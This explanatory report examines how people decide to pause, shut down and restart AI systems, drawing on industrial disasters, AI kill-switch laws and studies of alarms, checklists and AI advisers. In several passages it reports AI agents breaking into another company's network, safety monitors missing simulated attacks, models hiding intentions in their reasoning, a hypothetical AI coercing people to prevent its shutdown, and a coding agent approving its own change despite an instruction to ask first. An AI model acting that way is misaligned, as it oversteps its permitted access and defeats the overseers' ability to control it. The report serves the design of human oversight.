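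A less disruptive measure is justified at a lower probability of danger. In the earlier example, the threshold for a full stop is 2%. If cutting off an agent's network access causes a tenth as much disruption as a full stop and prevents 80% of the harm, it is worth doing when the chance of danger is above about 0.25%. But a nervous overseer may take the milder step, feel relieved and put off the full stop that a real breach requires.

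Pauses also work better when people can undo them. In an undated post, OpenAI says it noticed unwanted behaviour during limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. Staff paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model's safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. If OpenAI had deleted the model, it would have lost the work and the chance to study what went wrong.

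A badly designed shutdown can also destroy evidence. OpenAI avoided this in July by preserving the data in its compromised package store when it took the store offline. The bill in Congress would require companies to preserve records, including the model itself, for investigators. An automatic trip could save a copy of the run before shutting it down, as long as copying didn't give a dangerous agent more time to act.

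Shutting down a system can leave other dangers to manage. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its safety systems have to cool it as well as stop the reaction. Similarly, if an AI system directs ambulances, turning it off is safe only if dispatchers have another way to send them. Companies whose AI systems provide services that people need should prepare an alternative before they install an automatic shutdown.

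### Monitors that miss dangerous activity

Default pauses and automatic trips work only if something detects the danger. Nobody at OpenAI received an alert during the attack on Hugging Face, so a default pause would not have helped.

In tests related to its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to company figures reported by Axios. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of them. If each attack had an independent 50% chance of detection on each run, fewer than one in 1,000 would have escaped all ten. Some attacks were evidently much harder for the monitoring to recognise than others, so running the same monitor again would not solve the problem. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and newer monitors may do better.

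OpenAI's system also looks at models' written reasoning, but Fortune points out that this reasoning may not reflect what a model is doing. OpenAI told reporters that it designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

Simple industrial sensors fail too. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. So people still need to watch for trouble and be able to order a stop themselves, although they may become less watchful if they assume the automatic system will catch everything.

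### The decision to restart

Many chemical plants have automatic trips that close valves or cut off heat when the pressure or temperature passes a limit. A trip prevents a frightened operator from waiting too long, but someone usually has to decide when to restart the plant. An oil spill in Michigan shows how that decision can go wrong.

On 25 July 2010, a pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge burst during a planned shutdown. The nearest pump station shut down automatically within minutes, according to InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. The control-room staff did not realise the pipe had burst. They blamed the alarms on column separation, in which part of a pipeline isn't completely full of oil, and restarted the line twice the next morning.

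The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that leaked. More than 17 hours after the rupture, a supervisor had just approved a third restart when a gas company technician called to report oil on the ground.

Enbridge already had a rule that should have prevented this. In 1991, its staff had also blamed alarms on column separation and faulty instruments, and had pumped oil into a burst pipeline for more than an hour. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB's account of how that spill led to a rule that staff must shut down a line if they could not resolve a problem within ten minutes. In 2010, staff failed to follow the company's shutdown procedures through three shifts, the NTSB's chair told reporters, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

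The staff thought column separation explained the alarms. An analyst judged the alarms false, and the operator, shift lead and supervisor did not look for another cause. When they saw that much less oil was reaching the far end than they were pumping in, they attributed that to column separation too. The NTSB blamed poor training and teamwork, and there is no sign in its account that the staff were frightened. Operators had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment. OpenAI's responders could make the same mistake by treating a familiar explanation as conclusive.

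A restart should be an easier decision than an emergency stop, because people have time to calm down and investigate. But once the system has stopped, the danger may feel less urgent while the losses from the delay keep growing. OpenAI had two days between finding the break-in and resuming its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and it still resumed them too soon.

After a pause, responders should therefore have to justify restarting the system. Before they do, they could write down what they think happened and what result would prove them wrong. At Enbridge, that result might have been oil still not arriving after ten minutes of pumping. Responders could then restart a small part of the system and watch it closely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one before letting them resume. Stock exchanges can reopen on a timer because a halt only has to give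 traders time, but waiting 15 minutes won't make an AI system with an unrepaired flaw any safer.

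## Who should have the authority to stop an AI system?

Decision rights are written rules on who has the authority to order a pause, a shutdown or a restart. Without them, an overseer may have to work out who is in charge while the danger grows, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon did.

Unclear authority can also add to people's fear. An on-call engineer who isn't sure they are allowed to stop a run may fear both what the agents are doing and being blamed for overstepping. If they have to ask permission, they also have to persuade someone else. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a breach was enough to justify stopping. If the manager who approves shutdowns requires a 50% chance, the company's real threshold is 50%, even if the engineer would stop at 2%.

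However, asking the duty manager can be a relief, because the manager then shares the blame. A clear rule to call the manager might therefore frighten an engineer less than having no rule. No experiment seems to have compared the two, so the evidence comes from workplaces and accident inquiries.

### Why people with the right to stop work often carry on

Many companies in dangerous industries give all their workers stop-work authority, written permission to halt any job that looks unsafe. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018). They found that stopping a job depends on procedures, equipment and other people as well as on a worker's willingness.

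*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) summarises the factors that mattered to individual workers in one study, including fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, and job security. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping. But having the right to stop work doesn't remove the fear of using it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped work.

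Policies that give workers the right to stop unsafe work can add to their fear of blame. Companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to do so, which turns the right into a duty. If an accident follows, managers can blame the worker for carrying on. An engineer who had signed a similar pledge for an AI system could expect trouble both for stopping it needlessly and for failing to stop it when it was unsafe.

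Training people to be more assertive hasn't solved the problem either. Havinga and colleagues cite aviation courses that made trainees more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises, but research has not found that this kind of crew training improves safety overall.

Their own study describes a workplace where stopping was easy. Over three months, a researcher observed work at a water utility and went out with six of its repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed over almost half their jobs, in whole or in part, usually because another crew had better tools or more people. Nobody asked them to justify it. Operators also knew that colleagues had stopped work because they were tired and had not been punished.

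Written procedures had much less influence. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a crew only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Crews ignored items they considered impossible, since the next crew would face the same problem. They were also more reluctant to stop if customers had no water, if stopping would leave an open hole in the road, or if no other crew was available.

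This evidence comes from one company, where most jobs were leaks rather than emergencies, but it suggests that people stop more readily when someone else can take over the work. An AI company could let engineers pass a suspicious run to a team that would save it, check it and resume it if it was harmless. Engineers would then feel more like they were handing over a job than cancelling a colleague's experiment.

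### Piper Alpha

At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, an explosion hit Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people. Two nearby platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil ashore through pipes connected to Piper Alpha's. A valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so some of their oil flowed back onto the burning platform. The oil fed a fire around the gas pipelines, which burst one after another.

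According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), the Tartan platform began to stop its oil production at about 10:40 p.m. and the Claymore platform at about 11 p.m. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil earlier would probably have made a difference, but that the Piper Alpha platform was doomed once the first gas pipeline burst at about 10:20. To save it, the other platforms would have had to act within about 20 minutes of the first explosion.

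Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to lost communications, because the first explosions cut Piper Alpha off from the neighbouring platforms. Divided authority may also have contributed. BTW Media points out that Piper Alpha's manager had no direct control over the other platforms, so all of them needed rehearsed rules for an emergency on another platform. But separate ownership can't explain the whole delay, because Texaco's platform, Tartan, stopped about 20 minutes before Claymore, which had the same operator as Piper Alpha.

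With a rule to stop pumping after losing contact with a burning neighbour, operators could have acted without making a phone call or getting permission. AI companies could agree on similar rules with the cloud providers that run their systems. For example, if a provider saw an agent attacking other customers and could not reach its developer, the provider could cut the agent off.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that operators on Piper Alpha had probably restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance staff had removed its safety valve. The platform tracked such work with written permits, but the inquiry found that the permit system was inadequate and that staff did not follow it, were not properly trained in it and were not monitored. New arrivals with offshore experience might get little more than a booklet as safety training. Macleod and Richardson do not list fear among the reasons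 the other platforms were slow to stop.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The officer had missed or misunderstood the instruction that it was a test and believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones and television stations that had carried the alert.

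| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the post, having not known the password for Twitter |
| 8:26 | State officials call the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which doesn't answer |
| 8:30 | They call again, and a FEMA official helps them issue a new message |
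| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

These times come from MPR News (2018) and Civil Beat (2018). According to Civil Beat, state officials initially said they had needed FEMA's authorisation, but a federal inspector general found that they had not. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the inspector general also found that officials were unsure how to send a false-alarm notice.

The lack of a ready procedure better explains the first 19 minutes. The mistaken belief about authority can't explain them, because nobody called FEMA until 8:26. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded that neither the alert nor the delay would have happened if Hawaii had had reasonable safeguards and protocols. The FCC also faulted the supervision of the drill, which was affected by a misunderstanding between two shift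 supervisors.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) told the Senate that the slow correction had worsened widespread public panic. The FCC attributed the delay mainly to poor preparation, and there is little evidence about how frightened the officials handling the alert were.

Before Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, one officer could send an alert without anyone else confirming it. The state's emergency management agency then began requiring two people for both tests and real warnings, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). This should prevent one mistaken person from alarming the state, but it would not help officials correct a false alert faster. For that, they needed a prewritten message and clear permission to send it. Similarly, an AI company would need a tested way to restart a system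 after a needless stop and a named person who could approve the restart.

### Three ways to assign authority

A company could let anyone on the front line stop a system, give the decision to one incident commander, or require approval from a senior manager or a second person.

Letting front-line workers stop the system is fastest, because the person who notices the danger can act on it. Havinga and colleagues cite a well-known account of aircraft carriers, on which even the lowest-ranking crew can suspend flight operations. Roads & Bridges' *Stopping Work is a Leadership Skill*, a trade commentary, advises workers to stop, secure the area and only then tell their supervisors, because having to ask first weakens their authority. This works only if managers also support people who stop for a false alarm, since workers will otherwise wait for proof of danger.

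A single commander can prevent the confusion of several people giving orders. In US fire services, the first officer to arrive takes command and keeps it until a more senior officer formally takes over, so everyone knows who is in charge and reports from different teams reach one person. A similar system could have helped at OpenAI, where leaders handling the July outage did not know what other staff had seen in May and June. But the commander may be asleep, overloaded or wrong, and if fear leads the commander to settle on the wrong explanation, the whole response will follow it.

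If two people must agree to stop an AI system, the second can catch a panicked or malicious decision. The second person may be calmer because they have just joined the incident, and a senior manager may know about consequences that an engineer can't see. But requiring two people delays the stop, and either of them can prevent it by hesitating.

Invented figures show how much it can matter who has this authority. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real. Each responder, judging independently, would stop 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones. A needless stop counts as one unit of harm.

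| Who can order a stop | Real dangers missed | Needless stops | Total harm if a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless stop | Total harm if it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three responders | 0.4 | 257 | 277 | 258 |
| One commander | 10 | 95 | 595 | 115 |
| Two people who must agree | 18 | 9.5 | 910 | 46 |

Letting any responder stop the system does the least harm if misses are much worse than needless stops. If the two are almost equally bad, as they could be when people depend on the system, requiring agreement does the least harm. The table doesn't include the time a second approval takes, which would make requiring agreement worse in a fast-moving incident.

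It also assumes that people judge independently, an assumption the Reactor Safety Study made about its three operators. If three engineers on the same call always agreed, all three arrangements would produce the same results as the commander's. A second approver therefore helps most by looking at different evidence, or at least by forming a view before hearing the first person's.

Letting front-line staff stop an AI system is most dangerous when one frightened person can shut off a vital service. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps that supply a city's water. An engineer who sees it behaving oddly could panic and shut it down, cutting off water to homes and hospitals. The company could let the engineer switch the pumps to manual control alone but require a second person's approval to shut the pumps down. One person's judgement should be enough to stop a research run that the company can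 save and resume.

The authority to stop a system also doesn't have to include the authority to restart it. A company could let anyone pause a run, give one commander control of the response, and require two people to approve a restart, when there is usually more time to decide. A second opinion might have helped OpenAI before it resumed its tests on 7 July. Nobody has tested this combination of rules on people overseeing AI.

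### Decision rights at AI companies

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI commits to clarifying who may pause or stop activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, coordinate warnings to affected organisations and approve restoration. It also plans to specify which teams must join the response to a misbehaving model and which behaviour requires escalation, such as attempts to get around boundaries or unauthorised coordination between agents.

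Listing the decisions separately is useful because they may suit different people. A security engineer may be the best person to isolate a machine but not know which company to warn. But OpenAI does not say who will have authority over each decision, or whether it will protect staff who order a stop in good faith that proves unnecessary. Without that protection, an engineer could have clear authority and still be afraid to use it.

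It is still unclear whether the on-call staff made the decision in the June alert or only gave advice. A log of who had the authority to decide and what they chose would settle this.

Companies also need to agree on when to escalate. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalating risks in companies' safety frameworks. It recommended well-defined protocols and regular exercises. OpenAI's plan for triggers based on severity is a step towards this, but it covers only one company and was still in development when OpenAI described it.

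A threshold for escalation would leave less to personal judgement. An engineer told to escalate any theft of administrator credentials doesn't have to decide whether it is alarming enough to wake a manager. But a fixed list of triggers will miss new kinds of behaviour, so staff would still need permission to escalate something just because it worries them.

### Who controls each switch?

The person with authority to order a shutdown may not control the hardware or software needed to carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that people can interrupt an AI system at several technical levels, from chips and power supplies to networks and software. Each level has one or more owners who can operate its switch, and they may not include the AI's developer.

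The switches also vary in how much they disrupt. Network switches range from blocking one address to disconnecting many, and physical ones range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the shutdown had worked.

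The systems involved in the Hugging Face incident had several owners. OpenAI could stop its own test runs, but its agents had also gained control of software running on Modal, a cloud provider, and had used one machine there to join Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face could disconnect that machine from the network, but shutting it down was up to Modal or its customer. Even an overseer with full authority inside OpenAI would have lost time if they had to find a contact for each owner during the attack.

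*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), ranks the possible responses, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
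| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies and data centre operators | One missed connection is enough to defeat it |
| Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

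A company could turn a ladder like this into a list of names and phone numbers, and practise calling them. The exercise would at least show which owners don't answer in the middle of the night. The list would be less useful against an agent that can copy itself to new machines faster than people can make the calls. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that this limit also applies to their analysis of power cuts.

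### Laws and bills on shutdown

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, stop them safely with a button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but each organisation decides who may stop which systems.

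Article 14 also has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the rule doesn't require two people to stop the system. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

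California began considering a shutdown requirement in September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on the 18th reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. The order asks experts to consider an emergency shutoff alongside independent audits but does not yet require a shutoff, according to *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026). Newsom named experts to work on it on 23 September. State agencies had until 16 November to recommend shutoff mechanisms, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). Recommendations alone would not require companies to install a shutoff mechanism.

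The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting commerce and intelligence officials. It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

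The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend.

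That sounds like the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of it.

The bill's reporting deadline also limits how much it could help during an incident. Companies would have up to 15 days to report one, while the attack on Hugging Face took about two days. A government order could still matter if a company refused to stop a dangerous system, but companies would also need engineers who have the authority to stop one immediately.

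Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and to kill-switch legislation from Representative Tom Kean. As introduced, a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published a summary of planned changes that would let states keep stronger protections, but the sponsors had not released the new text by late November.

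Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would do it. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. Even if they could, backup generators might keep it running, as they did for data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed.

The criticism applies only partly to H.R. 9917, since the bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down. That should help when the developer still controls the system. It would help much less when another company has adapted the model and runs it on rented machines, because the department could lawfully order a shutdown that the developer has no way to carry out.

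### The decider's state of mind

Some of these texts do address how people think. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This could help an engineer who trusts an agent's assurance that it is running an approved test. But the article doesn't mention fear, acute stress or pressure from colleagues, any of which could keep even a well-trained overseer from using the stop button.

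Colgan and colleagues come closest to addressing fear when they warn that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown. For example, an agent might threaten to publish a manager's private messages. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown could make coercion easier, because the agent would need to frighten only one of them to prevent it. If either person could order the shutdown alone, the agent would have to frighten both.

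The penalties in H.R. 9917 apply to companies, but an engineer might still fear being blamed for a $20 million fine. Depending on how managers treat staff, that fear could lead them to stop systems needlessly or make them reluctant to report incidents.

A law could also protect people who stop a system for good reasons and turn out to be wrong. Somani and colleagues recommend safeguards for employees of AI developers who report risks. Extending those safeguards to employees who act on the risks would give some protection to an on-call engineer who stops a system before the danger is certain.

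## Which alarms, checklists and AI assistants help people under stress?

An engineer with the authority to stop an AI system still has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. Alarms, checklists and AI assistants can help with both, though few studies of these tools deliberately put participants under stress.

### Alarm floods and false alarms

On 24 July 1994 an explosion hit Texaco's oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even a calm operator could not have read them all, let alone worked out which ones mattered.

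False alarms cause harm more gradually, by leading some nurses to ignore alarms or switch them off. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 86% to 99.5% of alarms from hospital patient monitors are false, and that intensive-care nurses respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study, a nurse recalled a patient whose blood pressure dropped suddenly while a colleague was facing the other way. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but did not recover as well as staff had hoped.

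Security teams have a similar problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures from Vectra AI, a security company, showing that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They couldn't deal with 67% of them and reported that 83% were false. Examining a day's alerts for one minute each would take about 75 hours. If the teams chose at random which alerts to examine, they would miss about 510 of the roughly 760 real ones every day. In practice, they learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless and ignore those. This is sensible, but it means they can miss a real attack that triggers one of those alerts.

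In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked people to judge whether simulated security alarms were real. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes the test system, reports that 51 participants each judged 50 alarms with no time limit. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its precision, the share of alarms people called real that were real, was 47% lower. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

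Precision falls when a larger share of alarms are false, even if people are just as good at telling real alarms from false ones, so the drop in precision doesn't show that false alarms made anyone's judgement worse. Someone who correctly identifies 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% if half of all alarms are real, but 39% if only 14% are. The longer time suggests that these participants kept checking alarms instead of dismissing them all, though an overseer might behave differently after months of false alarms.

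A 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, described by Layman and Roden, is better evidence that experience with false alarms does harm. Some participants trained on alarms that were real 52% of the time, and others on alarms that were real only 12% of the time. Everyone then judged a set of alarms in which 32% were real. Those who had trained with more real alarms caught more threats and accepted fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just readier to raise the alarm.

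If this carries over, overseers who see almost no real incidents at work may need drills that contain many more. Better alarms would help too. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which training nurses to manage alarms, including setting them for individual patients, reduced alarm fatigue and false alarms. An AI company could similarly set different alarm limits for an agent that tests security and one that answers customers' questions.

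Designers often overlook the person who reads the alerts. *After the Breach* (2024) reviewed 11 systems for analysing security alerts and found that only one took account of analysts' time and only one considered how easily they could interpret the results. It also describes a system that raised few enough alerts to be practical but marked the whole record of a computer's activity as malicious. An engineer who got that alert at three in the morning would know something was wrong but not where to look.

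### Incidents in AI cloud services

The best figures on alerts about AI services come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives businesses access to GPT models, with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The data cover June 2020 to February 2024.

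| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people detected | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to bring an incident under control (in units that hide the real times) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Across both kinds of detection, about 9% of the generative-AI incidents were false alarms, compared with about 4% of the others. Both rates are far lower than those from hospitals and security teams, perhaps because Microsoft's monitors often open an incident only after detecting a pattern. One monitor opened an incident only if more than 4% of calls to a service failed over an hour.

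The generative-AI monitors raised more false alarms and also left more problems for people to find, so changing their sensitivity would have improved one figure and worsened the other. Chen and colleagues note that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other services, and that 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors may well have improved since 2024.

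These incidents mostly involved slow services, failed deployments and poor answers. Agents that break into other computers may be much harder to detect, especially if they hide their actions. The study also did not measure the engineers' stress.

Chen and colleagues found that engineers dealt with incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide. The guides probably helped, but companies also tend to write them for problems they have seen before, which would be quicker to fix anyway. Surgeons have run a randomised trial, which can separate the two effects.

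### Checklists in emergencies

In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published a trial of checklists for crises in the operating room, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Seventeen surgical teams from three hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and relied on memory for the rest. Every team did better with the checklists, and overall the teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with them and 23% without them.

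This is a large effect, and the trial compared each team with itself, so the result can't be due to better teams happening to get the checklists. However, the researchers said it was unclear whether checklists would help as much with real patients, according to Medical Xpress (2013). The trial also doesn't show whether checklists help most when people are frightened, because it didn't compare stressed teams with calm ones.

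Other simulations have had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one in which a written aid cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial in which checklists made no significant difference to how primary-care staff handled simulated emergencies in their own workplaces. Staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76% of cases, and many teams struggled to use a mask and bag to help the patient breathe. A checklist can remind someone to give an injection, but it won't teach them how during an emergency. Likewise, an engineer who reads "revoke the agent's credentials" on a checklist needs to have done it before.

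Stress may also impair practised steps less than other parts of a task. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. During an AI incident, an engineer might similarly isolate the right machine but forget to tell anyone.

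### When the procedure doesn't fit

Checklists work best when somebody has foreseen the emergency. For unforeseen ones, British fire services let incident commanders depart from standard procedure under certain conditions, such as to save a life or stop an incident from getting worse. But those conditions are also likely to be stressful, and stress can push people towards habits and rules, as Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*.

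Forty-three experienced commanders went through two simulated incidents. In one, five young children had fallen into a remote sinkhole, and the rules allowed commanders to depart from procedure to save them. In the other, a fire in a flat posed little danger, and the standard procedure was enough. Only 10 commanders departed from procedure for the children, while 23 did so for the fire. Five did what the guidance intended, departing from procedure for the children and following it for the fire.

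A blood test of immune cells indicated that the sinkhole was the more stressful incident, but the commanders' own ratings barely differed, ending at 6.6 out of 10 for the sinkhole and 6.2 for the fire. The researchers also did not vary stress separately from the incident, so other differences between the two incidents could explain the result. For example, even a calm commander might refuse to break procedure at the sinkhole by lowering a firefighter with equipment that could not lift them out again, but be willing to break it at the fire by sending in one crew without a second to protect it.

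An engineer facing a new kind of AI behaviour is in a similar position. A company can write a procedure for a leaked password, but it is unlikely to have one for agents that use a software package repository as a message board. A rule to use judgement in unusual cases may require flexible thinking when stress makes it hardest. Engineers relying on judgement may also improvise when a procedure applies, as more than half of the commanders did at a fire that the standard procedure covered.

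A company could reduce both risks by writing a single fallback procedure for incidents that no other procedure covers. Its steps might be to cut off the agent's network access, save its logs and call a colleague. An engineer who had practised these steps and fell back on habit would be containing the problem, and could improvise later with more time and help.

### AI advice under pressure

AI assistants can now read the logs and suggest what went wrong. This could spare an overloaded engineer much of the searching, but bad advice can hurt more than good advice helps. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. They sometimes saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care.

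When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% means they worried more about patients who weren't emergencies than about those who were. The AI misled them on cases they handled easily on their own. The account describes no attempt to put participants under stress.

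Hou and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had little time to look at the problem before seeing it. People who had enough time after seeing the suggestion evaluated it better and were less likely to follow it blindly. These studies tested the effect of time, so they don't show what fear would do. But if fear also makes people settle on an answer too soon, an assistant's confident suggestion would be an easy one to accept.

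The order in which an engineer sees the evidence and the assistant's explanation may therefore matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. An assistant could first show the relevant log entries and give its own explanation only after the engineer has written one down. Conklin and colleagues cite a study of a working security centre that similarly advises showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations. Waiting for the engineer's explanation adds a minute or so, which is less risky if the agent has already lost its network access.

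AI companies have another reason to be careful, because an assistant that runs on the same model as the agents under investigation may make the same mistakes. An assistant that can act also needs an overseer. In the conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, the incident manager J. Paul Reed describes a coding agent whose user had told it to ask for confirmation before making a change. Instead, it passed the work to a second agent and approved the result on the user's behalf, which caused an incident. Reed also says that relying too much on AI can double recovery times, but he bases this on stories about individual incidents, not a controlled comparison.

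### An AI adviser in a control room

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI adviser helps when alarms pile up. In the experiment, 47 people ran a simulated chemical plant through three faults, one of which set off a flood of alarms. Everyone had written procedures on screen. About half also had the adviser, which identified the likely cause and recommended actions, sometimes including an exact control setting.

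People with the adviser reacted faster, recovered from alarms sooner and followed the procedure more closely. Yet the plant ended up in much the same state in both groups, and people without the adviser scored higher for overall performance. That score is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in one place by recovery time and in another by how correctly people stabilised the plant. The adviser increased people's awareness of the situation according to the abstract, but decreased it according to the results section.

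During the alarm flood, people with the adviser found it difficult to recover the plant and follow the recommendations precisely. But most comparisons averaged all three faults, so it's unclear how much the adviser helped or hurt during the flood. The experiment also varied workload without inducing stress, and its adviser was a much narrower tool than today's assistants. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge an assistant by speed alone.

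### Sending fewer alerts to a busy person

Software could send people fewer alerts when they are busy. Conklin and colleagues propose this for submarines, where a sailor may have to watch for cyberattacks while tracking other vessels. Their software would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. For example, tracking more than 15 vessels would count as a high load, as would three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. When the load is high, the software would deal with more of the minor alerts itself and show the sailor only the most serious ones.

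An attack may do the most harm at the busiest moments, so the software would estimate exposure to attack separately and pass on more alerts whenever the submarine was communicating with the outside. Conklin and colleagues also want it to keep every alert it handles for later inspection, and to make people review a sample regularly so that they don't come to trust it blindly. The design assumes that such data can predict how well someone reviews alerts, which they describe as a hypothesis. They have not tested the design with people.

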